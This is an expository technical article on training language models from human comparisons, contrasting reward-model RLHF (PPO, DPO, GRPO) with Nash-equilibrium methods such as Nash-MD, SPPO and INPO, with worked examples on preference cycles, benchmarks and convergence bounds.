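# Is game-theoretic preference training worth using instead of reward-model RLHF?

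## How models are trained on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. A developer starts with a model trained on a very large corpus to predict text, fine-tunes it on example answers so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing it, and then asks people which of two answers they prefer. Their choices supply the training signal. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of a longer process called post-training, which now also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

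Standard RLHF turns people's choices into a numerical score and trains the model to score well. A smaller body of research drops the score and treats training as a game between two models, looking for a strategy that no opponent beats on average, called a Nash equilibrium. The two approaches can produce different models when people's preferences do not fit on a single scale.

### From choices to a score

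Each item of preference data contains a prompt, two responses and a choice between them. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with an explanation and a new date. The other advises the student to use being busy as an excuse and leave the professor to deal with it. The annotator chooses the polite one. Having an annotator choose a response is typically cheaper than having one write a good answer, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

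To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and it equates the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula follows if people perceive the worth of each response with independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution and pick whichever seems better at that moment.

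The Bradley-Terry model makes a strong assumption about how preferences combine. Score gaps add up, so odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, the model implies that they prefer A to C by four to one. It therefore cannot represent a preference cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The network that produces the scores is the reward model. It takes one response to a prompt and returns a single number, and developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small output layer. Training minimises

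$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected. The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected response higher, and it approaches zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. The quantities of data can be modest. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the template for RLHF, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed, by Lambert's account.

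With the reward model fixed, the developer trains the language model itself. In this literature the language model is a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The RLHF objective is expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

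The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The penalty is included because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimized against it without constraint will produce badly written responses that score well. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

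### Four ways to train the policy

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic reward-model RLHF. The current policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the trainer subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward the response will receive from there on. The token's advantage is the reward the response actually received minus that estimate. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. Since the trainer often takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses, PPO also tracks how far each token's probability has moved and stops moving it further once the change passes a set limit. PPO needs memory for four large networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

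Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves an expression in the policy only:

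$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO therefore still assumes a scalar reward. The reward has just moved inside the policy.

Plain DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs, so it can go wrong on responses that the set does not cover. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible responses and data that compare only the first two. In that case, a policy that nearly always gives the third response can minimise the DPO loss just as well as one that always gives the winner. Iterative DPO addresses this weakness by adding new comparisons each round. The current model writes fresh responses, a preference oracle picks winners and losers among them, and the model is trained with DPO on the new pairs. The preference oracle is whatever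 supplies the comparisons during training, which can be people, a reward model, a model that compares responses directly, or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses).

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, keeps reinforcement learning and PPO's limit on step size but drops the value model. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the response gets that same advantage. GRPO is now best known for training reasoning models, where a program that checks the answer often replaces the reward model, but it also works with a reward model.

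### How researchers score the results

Hiring people to compare every new model is slow and expensive, so most papers on these methods report results from automatic benchmarks that use an LLM judge. This practice relies on a finding in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that strong language models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another.

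AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of one fixed opponent. It has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, serves as both opponent and judge. For each instruction, the judge gives the probability that it prefers the model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo. Long answers inflate the win rate. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raises its own score from 50% to 64.3%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. It then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. With this correction, the same request for detail yields only 51.6%. Papers commonly report both the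 raw and length-controlled win rates.

Arena-Hard also reports a win rate against a fixed opponent, on harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. GPT-4 Turbo rated the prompts for qualities such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. The benchmark's 500 prompts, mostly technical problems, are a sample of the high scorers. The judge writes its own solution first, then compares the model's answer with the baseline's (an older GPT-4) on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. The final step fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons, so the benchmark also relies on the scalar assumption.

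MT-Bench is the oldest and coarsest of these tests. A GPT-4-based judge grades a model's answers to 160 prompts, giving a score out of ten instead of a win rate. Among twenty leading models of early 2024, Li and colleagues found that MT-Bench distinguished only 22.6% of pairs with statistical confidence, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard. A gap of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

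### Preferences as a game

A model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo doesn't show how it would do against another opponent. If preferences are cyclic, a model can beat GPT-4 Turbo comfortably and still lose to a model that GPT-4 Turbo beats. Game-theoretic training therefore aims for a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent.

Game-theoretic preference training uses a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and returns the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a person prefers the first. The only constraint is that the probabilities for the two orders must sum to one. Developers can train the model on the same data as a reward model, by maximising the likelihood of the annotators' choices, or they can start with a prompted LLM judge and refine it. Because the preference model doesn't have to score each response individually, it can represent cyclic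 preferences.

Averaging over prompts and over the responses that two policies write gives $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$, the probability that $\pi$ wins a comparison against $\pi'$. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose to look for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The objective scores each candidate policy $\pi$ by its win rate against the opponent that does best against it, then selects the candidate with the highest score. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because its opponent may be an exact copy of it. If policies can randomise, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy does guarantee one half. This policy, called the Nash equilibrium policy, wins at least half the time on average against any other policy under the given preference model.

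Munos and colleagues add KL penalties to the game, similar to the one in the RLHF objective. These penalties keep both players near a reference policy and make the equilibrium unique. The group's training algorithm, Nash-MD, approximates that equilibrium by playing the policy against a blend of itself and the reference.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in pairwise majority comparison. Where one exists, the unpenalised equilibrium gives that response every time. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the top-scoring response is also the Condorcet winner (ties aside), so a policy free to choose any response gives that response under either objective.

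Preference cycles can arise even when each person is consistent. Zeng and colleagues describe three people who rank three answers, from best to worst, as $y_3, y_1, y_2$; $y_2, y_3, y_1$; and $y_1, y_2, y_3$. Two of the three prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. A reward model trained on their pooled choices has to misrepresent at least one of those majorities.

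### A worked example

A numerical example from Munos and colleagues shows how much this matters for the trained policy. It has three responses and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, type 2 always prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and type 3 always prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. On the other two pairs, each type picks either response with equal probability. Type 1 makes up $1/3 - \epsilon$ of the population, and types 2 and 3 make up $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ each.

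When $\epsilon = 0.1$, the shares are 23.3%, 38.3% and 38.3%. The population then prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ with probability $0.233 + 0.767/2 = 0.617$, and the same calculation gives 0.692 for $y_1$ over $y_3$ and for $y_3$ over $y_2$. These preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

| Response | Wins against $y_1$ | Wins against $y_2$ | Wins against $y_3$ | Bradley-Terry score | Equilibrium weight |
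|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.500 | 0.383 | 0.692 | 0.10 | 0.383 |
| $y_2$ | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.308 | −0.10 | 0.383 |
| $y_3$ | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.233 |

Suppose the developer collects equal numbers of each comparison and fits a Bradley-Terry reward. The fitted reward ranks $y_1$ first because $y_1$ wins one comparison by more than it loses the other. It also implies that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ about 55% of the time, but they prefer $y_2$ 62% of the time. A policy that maximises this reward with no KL penalty always gives $y_1$, so it loses 62% of comparisons against a policy that always gives $y_2$.

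The ranking also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they had seen $y_1$ against $y_2$ twice as often as the other pairs, the same procedure would have put $y_2$ first, even though nobody's preferences had changed. A perfectly fitted preference model would be the same in both cases.

In a three-way cycle like this one, the equilibrium weight of each response is proportional to the margin over one half in the comparison between the other two. The margins are 0.192 for the pair without $y_1$, 0.192 for the pair without $y_2$ and 0.117 for the pair without $y_3$. They sum to 0.5, which gives weights of 0.383, 0.383 and 0.233. Against an opponent who always gives $y_1$, this mixture wins $0.383 \times 0.5 + 0.383 \times 0.617 + 0.233 \times 0.308 = 0.5$ of comparisons, and it does equally well against $y_2$ and $y_3$.

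The equilibrium policy and the reward maximiser therefore tie head to head here. The equilibrium policy's advantage is its win rate against its strongest opponent, which is 50%, compared with 38% for the reward maximiser. A KL penalty already gives reward-model RLHF some of this protection. With a reference policy that picks the three responses equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum of the ordinary RLHF objective picks $y_1$ 67% of the time, $y_3$ 24% and $y_2$ 9%, and no opponent beats it in more than 54% of comparisons.

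Munos and colleagues also argue that a near-even mixture represents a diverse population more faithfully than a single response. That seems fair when the types are equally common, but it is less convincing with $\epsilon = 0.1$. In that case $y_2$, the favourite of the smallest group, gets 38% of the weight, while $y_3$, the favourite of 38% of people, gets only 23%. The equilibrium guarantees something about pairwise contests, and it represents groups in proportion only by accident. Their point about stability is stronger. As $\epsilon$ passes through zero, the equilibrium weights shift smoothly, whereas the unpenalised reward maximiser jumps from always giving $y_1$ to always giving $y_2$.

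### The practical question

A real prompt has a vast number of possible responses, the preference oracle is noisy, and no training run reaches an exact optimum. The practical question is whether training towards the equilibrium gives a developer a better model than PPO, GRPO or iterative DPO would with the same comparison data and budget.

Proponents of Nash-based methods (Nash-MD and its relatives) would train to equilibrium because, they argue, pooled human preferences contain cycles and a scalar reward discards that information. More conservative developers would keep the scalar reward. They argue that cycles are too rare or too slight to matter, and that a model that scores one response at a time takes less compute to run and is easier to combine with other training signals. A third option is to judge responses in pairs without seeking an equilibrium. A direct comparison may be more accurate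 than the difference between two separate scores, and a developer can feed the results to an ordinary algorithm such as iterative DPO.

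## How Nash-based methods work and how they differ from iterative DPO

Nearly all Nash-based methods start from the same idealised update. For each prompt, round $t$ turns the current policy $\pi_t$ into

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\;\exp\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \text{opponent})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{P}(y \succ \text{opponent})$ is the win rate of response $y$ against responses drawn from some opponent policy. Responses that win more often gain probability, and the step size $\eta$ sets how much. With $\eta = 10$ and $\tau = 0$, a response that wins 60% of comparisons gains a factor of about 2.7 over one that wins 50%. The constant $\tau$ is the strength of the game's KL penalty, and it pulls every update back towards the initial model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The rule is a form of mirror descent, and with $\tau = 0$ it is the multiplicative-weights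 update from the theory of repeated games.

Computing this update exactly is infeasible for a language model because it requires the win rate of every possible response and a sum over all of them to make the probabilities add up to one. The methods differ in which opponent they use and how they approximate the update from a few samples.

### Nash-MD

The blended opponent that Munos and colleagues use in Nash-MD is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the initial model:

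$$\pi'(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}$$

In the language-model version, the current policy writes a response $y$ and the opponent writes a response $y'$ to the same prompt. The trainer uses the preference model's probability that $y$ is better as the reward, and moves the policy's parameters along

$$\nabla \log \pi(y)\left(\mathcal{P}(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

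so $y$ becomes more likely when the bracket is positive. Subtracting one half, the score of a tie, reduces the noise in the gradient without a value model. The procedure is close to ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model. The main difference is that the reward for a given response changes during training, because the opponent does.

Sampling whole responses from the geometric mixture is infeasible because normalising it would again need a sum over all responses, so the implementation mixes one token at a time. Given the text so far, the program averages the two networks' logits (the raw scores for each possible next token) with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, then samples the next token from the result. This does not exactly match the mixture in the formula, and Munos and colleagues leave the difference for later work.

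At $\alpha = 0$ the opponent is the current policy, so training is pure self-play. At $\alpha = 1$ the opponent is the initial model, and the policy is trained towards the best response to it. Neither extreme reliably leads to the equilibrium. A policy that beats the initial model may still lose to other opponents, and in self-play the opponent changes whenever the policy does, so training can cycle around the equilibrium without converging. In a summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha$ between 0.125 and 0.375.

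Nash-EMA, from the same paper, uses a different opponent, a network whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's past parameters. It is a substitute for fictitious play that needs less computation. In fictitious play, a classical method, each player responds to the mixture of all the other's past strategies. Averaging networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their behaviour, so Nash-EMA has no theoretical guarantee of its own.

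### SPPO

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) replaces reinforcement learning with regression. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, set $\tau = 0$ and make the current policy its own opponent. Writing $Z$ for the sum that normalises the probabilities and taking logarithms, the idealised update becomes

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z$$

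The right-hand side is one number per response, so the trainer can sample responses from $\pi_t$ and choose the new policy that minimises the squared difference between the two sides.

That leaves two unknowns. To estimate the win rate, SPPO samples $K$ responses to the prompt, has the preference model compare each with all $K$ (a response ties with itself), and averages. It replaces $\log Z$ with the constant $\eta/2$, which would be exactly right if every response won half its comparisons. The loss for each response is then

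$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(\hat{P}(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2$$

A response's probability should rise if its estimated win rate is above one half, fall if it is below, and stay the same if it equals one half.

Wu and colleagues used $K = 5$ and PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model. To match earlier work on iterative DPO, they trained only on the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores for each prompt. They ran three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each.

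They also set $\eta = 1000$, which makes the targets in the loss very large. With five samples, the highest possible win rate is 0.9, which gives a target of $1000 \times 0.4 = 400$. The new policy would have to make that response $e^{400}$ times as likely, and one pass over the prompts at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ is very unlikely to come close. While the target is far away, the gradient of the squared loss is almost constant, and it pushes each response up or down in proportion to $\hat{P} - 1/2$. SPPO as run is therefore closer to a policy gradient with the win rate as the reward than to an exact multiplicative-weights step. Wu and colleagues also note the link to policy gradients.

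The quality of the win-rate estimate seems to matter little. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the selected pair instead of all five responses, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds fell from 28.5% to 28.3%. The raw win rate fell more, from 31.0% to 28.2%.

### INPO

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) does not estimate the win rate at all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, also use the current policy as the opponent, but they keep the KL penalty. As in DPO, they compare two responses so that the normalising sum cancels. Define

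$$h(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \eta\tau \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}$$

This is the log-probability gap between the two responses under the new policy, measured against a blend of the initial and current models. The exact update makes $h(y,y')$ equal to $\eta$ times the difference between the two responses' win rates. INPO instead samples two responses from $\pi_t$, asks the preference oracle for one verdict, and minimises

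$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{INPO}} = \left(h(y_c, y_r) - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2$$

A constant target can replace the win rates because the least-squares fit averages over verdicts and opponents. For a single pair in isolation, with verdicts that vary at random, the best value of $h$ would be $\eta(\mathcal{P}(y \succ y') - 1/2)$. But $h$ is a difference between two numbers, one for each response, so it usually cannot fit every pair separately. The least-squares fit instead gives each response the average of the best values for its pairs. Since its opponents come from $\pi_t$, that average is $\eta(\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t) - 1/2)$, which SPPO estimates explicitly.

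The three-response cycle of Munos and colleagues (with $\epsilon = 0.1$) illustrates the averaging. Suppose the current policy gives each response a third of the time, and take $\eta = 10$ and $\tau = 0$. Fitting every pair exactly would require $y_2$ to be 1.17 above $y_1$, $y_1$ to be 1.92 above $y_3$, and $y_3$ to be 1.92 above $y_2$. No three numbers meet all of these requirements, so the regression produces a compromise of 0.25 for $y_1$, −0.25 for $y_2$ and 0 for $y_3$. These values correspond to the responses' win rates of 52.5%, 47.5% and 50% against the current policy.

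The argument requires both responses in a pair to be independent draws from $\pi_t$, but in the experiments they were not. Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses per prompt, ran a knockout tournament among them, and trained on the overall winner and loser. A good response is then paired with responses selected for being bad, so its average result no longer equals its win rate against the current policy. Training on the best and worst samples may well give a stronger signal, but the proof that the INPO loss recovers the mirror-descent update doesn't apply to pairs chosen this way.

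In the notation used here, their settings are $\eta = 200$ and $\eta\tau = 1/3$. The target gap is therefore 100 units of log-probability, and the reference mixes the initial model and the current model with weights of one third and two thirds.

### DNO and online IPO

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset et al., 2024) has two versions. The theoretical algorithm computes each sampled response's win rate against the current policy, applies the logistic function to the difference between two responses' win rates to get a soft label, and trains the new policy on those labels with cross-entropy loss. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no label can exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and each pair has a finite target.

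The practical DNO algorithm gives each selected pair a hard label, with one response preferred and the other rejected, and trains with the DPO loss. Wu and colleagues call it essentially the same as iterative DPO, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as an online version of DPO. According to Wu and colleagues, Rosset's group built the pairs in the DNO experiments from numerical scores that GPT-4 gave each response, and included GPT-4's own answers among the candidates. Numerical scores cannot form a cycle, so practical DNO's good performance did not come from an ability to represent cyclic preferences.

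Online IPO goes the other way: it starts as an ordinary preference loss and turns out to solve the game. Identity preference optimization (IPO) resembles DPO with a squared loss in place of the logistic one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

On a fixed dataset, IPO improves the policy against whichever policy wrote the data. Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that in online IPO, where the pairs come from the model being trained, the policy improves against itself. It can stop changing only once it is its own best response under the KL penalty, which is the definition of the equilibrium. Online IPO is thus closely related to Nash-MD with $\alpha = 0$, and the same group's IPO-MD draws its pairs from a Nash-MD-style mixture instead. INPO's loss reduces to the online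 IPO loss when $\eta\tau = 1$. Zhang and colleagues object that online IPO relies on policy-gradient steps, which may not reach the minimum.

### The same pair under three losses

An example with a single pair of responses shows where these methods differ from iterative DPO. Suppose the chosen response has an estimated win rate of 0.8 against the current policy, and the rejected one has 0.2. Let $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, with the current policy as its reference, and let $\eta = 10$ and $\eta\tau = 1/3$. Suppose also that earlier rounds have widened the log-probability gap between the two responses by 3 compared with the initial model.

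Write $u$ for the change in the chosen response's log-probability during this round and $v$ for the change in the rejected one's. The losses are then

- iterative DPO: $-\log\sigma\big(0.1(u - v)\big)$
- INPO: $\big((u - v) + 1 - 5\big)^2$, where the 1 is a third of the earlier widening
- SPPO, summed over the two responses: $(u - 3)^2 + (v + 3)^2$

| Change in chosen, rejected | Gap | Iterative DPO | INPO | SPPO |
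|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 16 | 18 |
| +2, −2 | 4 | 0.51 | 0 | 2 |
| −1, −5 | 4 | 0.51 | 0 | 20 |
| +3, −3 | 6 | 0.44 | 4 | 0 |
| +10, −10 | 20 | 0.13 | 256 | 98 |

The losses have different scales, so they can only be compared within a column. DPO's loss keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two responses. INPO and SPPO have a target gap, and their losses rise if the gap exceeds it. INPO's target is 4, rather than the 5 it would be without the earlier widening, because INPO also pulls the policy back towards the initial model.

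The second and third rows have the same gap, so DPO and INPO assign them the same loss, even though the chosen response has become less likely in the third row. Wu and colleagues consider this a weakness of pairwise losses, and cite earlier work in which DPO lowered the probability of rejected responses but barely changed that of chosen ones. SPPO gives each response its own target, so it strongly penalises the third row.

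These differences appear only once the policy has moved. At the start of a round, $u$ and $v$ are both zero, and all three losses push this pair's chosen response up and its rejected response down equally. At that point, the losses differ in how much weight they give each pair. DPO weights all pairs equally, SPPO gives more weight to pairs where one response is strongly preferred, and INPO gives less to pairs whose responses earlier rounds have already pushed apart.

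| Method | Loss | Target | Reference policy | Pairs used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Logistic, on the gap | None; a wider gap is always better | Current or initial model | Typically best and worst of several samples |
| SPPO | Squared, on each response | $\eta(\hat{P} - 1/2)$ for each response | Current model | Highest and lowest average score among 5 |
| INPO | Squared, on the gap | A gap of $\eta/2$ | Blend of initial and current models | Tournament winner and loser among 8 |

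None of the entries for iterative DPO mentions an equilibrium, and the DPO loss assumes a scalar reward. It is tempting to conclude that iterative DPO must fail on cycles in a way the other methods don't. The algebra suggests otherwise. Suppose the pairs are independent draws from $\pi_t$ and the reference is also $\pi_t$. At the minimum of the DPO loss, each response's average predicted win rate against $\pi_t$ equals its actual one. When preferences are fairly even, so that the logistic function is close to a straight line, this gives

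$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} \approx \frac{4}{\beta}\Big(\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big) + \text{constant}$$

which is the multiplicative-weights update with $\eta = 4/\beta$. Iterative DPO fits a scalar score, but it fits a new one each round, against the current policy's own responses. When people's preferences are cyclic, those scores can change order from one round to the next, just as the win rates do. Reward-model RLHF with a reward model that stays fixed throughout training lacks this property.

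The choice of reference model matters more here than the choice of loss. If iterative DPO keeps the initial model as its reference, the same approximation gives a KL-penalised best response to the current policy $\pi_t$. Zhang and colleagues warn that jumping to the best response each round is unstable, so they add an extra penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$.

### Self-play as imitation

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts iterative DPO, SPPO and INPO into one framework, starting from adversarial imitation learning, a technique from robotics. This technique trains a reward function to separate an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and trains the learner to earn a high reward by becoming hard to distinguish from the expert.

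To apply this to language models, they write the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_t)$, so that a single network represents both the policy and the reward. Preference training has no human expert to copy, so the policy's own responses, weighted by how often they win, replace the expert's data. The same responses, weighted by how often they lose, serve as the contrast. In effect, the policy learns to imitate its own responses after the preference oracle has filtered them.

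Within this framework, the algorithms differ in whether their losses limit the reward. Iterative DPO passes the difference in reward between the two groups through a logistic function, which corresponds to minimising a KL divergence, and nothing in the loss limits how large the reward can grow. SPPO and INPO use the difference directly and penalise the square of the reward. This corresponds to a $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, and keeps the optimal reward within fixed limits. In the numerical example, the DPO loss is still falling at a gap of 20, while the squared losses rise steeply. INPO also has its extra penalty for moving away from the initial model.

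Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that a bounded reward makes training more stable, and their bound on the distance from equilibrium grows with the square of the largest reward. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they compare methods that imitate reference answers from a fine-tuning dataset, with no preference oracle. The experiments therefore don't show that SPPO or INPO is more stable than iterative DPO. The paper also concludes that each of these algorithms is limited by what it imitates. In preference training, the limit would come from the preference oracle.

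### What is proved and what is run

The convergence theorems assume tabular policies or something equivalent, meaning that the trainer can set the probability of every response freely and solve each round's optimisation exactly. Some theorems guarantee last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy approaches the equilibrium. Others guarantee only average-iterate convergence, in which the mixture of all policies so far approaches it. To use that mixture, a developer would have to store the model from every round and pick one at random for each prompt. In practice, developers keep the last model.

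Munos and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for Nash-MD. With a suitable shrinking step size, the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium $\pi^*_\tau$ to the policy after $T$ updates satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)}$$

The summarisation experiments used $\tau = 0.008$ and 10,000 training steps, for which the formula gives a very loose bound of 12.5. The algorithm used in training also departs from the theorem. It takes one gradient step where the theorem assumes the optimisation is solved. It keeps $\alpha$ fixed, whereas in the theorem $\alpha$ equals $2/(t+2)$, so the opponent begins as the initial model and gradually becomes the current policy.

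Zhang and colleagues prove both kinds of convergence for the mirror-descent update behind INPO, assuming that each response's probability stays within a fixed factor of its value under the initial model. The last-iterate bound again shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, but its constant is at least $32/\tau^2$. With the $\tau$ from their experiments and three rounds of training, the bound is about 2.9 million. The theorem therefore establishes that the method eventually converges, but the bound is too large to be useful for a model after three rounds.

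SPPO's guarantee covers only the average of the policies across rounds. Wu and colleagues bound that average's duality gap, which in the unpenalised game is the best opponent's win rate minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. A gap of 0.1 means that some opponent wins 55% of the time. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds if the step size shrinks at the same rate, but the experiments used a step size of 1000 for three rounds and kept the last model. The framework of Li, Zhang and colleagues gives a guarantee for the average policy at the same rate, and they list the lack of one for the last policy as a limitation.

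The distinction matters when preferences are cyclic. In the three-response example, with exact multiplicative-weights updates, $\eta = 10$ and an even starting mixture, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is 0.024 at the start, 0.045 after one round and 0.086 after two. It keeps growing because, whenever the equilibrium gives some weight to every response, an update without a KL penalty can never bring the policy closer. The policy circles the equilibrium, so its average over the rounds can still converge if the step size is small enough, but a developer who keeps only the last model doesn't get that average.

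Several later methods try to fix this. ONPO, a successor to INPO, uses optimistic mirror descent, which treats the previous round's win rates as a forecast of the next round's. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that this reduces the duality gap from order $1/\sqrt{T}$ to order $1/T$ if the trainer knows those win rates. *Extragradient Preference Optimization* (2025) takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, then returns to the starting policy and uses those measurements for the real step, which reduces the circling.

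The KL penalty makes the last policy converge, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which depends on the initial model. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) periodically resets the penalty's reference policy to the current policy, so that the sequence of policies approaches the equilibrium of the original game. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a policy against several others at once, which can include earlier versions of the model, because a policy trained against a single opponent may learn responses that beat only that opponent.

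## The case for training towards a Nash equilibrium

Convergence guarantees are only useful if the equilibrium is worth reaching. Advocates of Nash-based methods give several reasons to think it is, some of which hold even if preference cycles are rare.

### What a reward cannot represent

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can score the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, assuming no pair is exactly tied. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, then A's score would have to be higher than itself. Without a cycle, the majority preferences put all the responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease along that order meet the requirement. Because the requirement concerns only the order of the scores, no scalar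 reward can match majority preferences that contain a cycle, whether or not it uses the Bradley-Terry model.

Checking sets of three responses is enough to tell whether there are any cycles. In a longer cycle, $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, and so on back to $y_1$. If $y_3$ beats $y_1$, the first three responses form a cycle. Otherwise, $y_1$ beats $y_3$, and dropping $y_2$ leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three.

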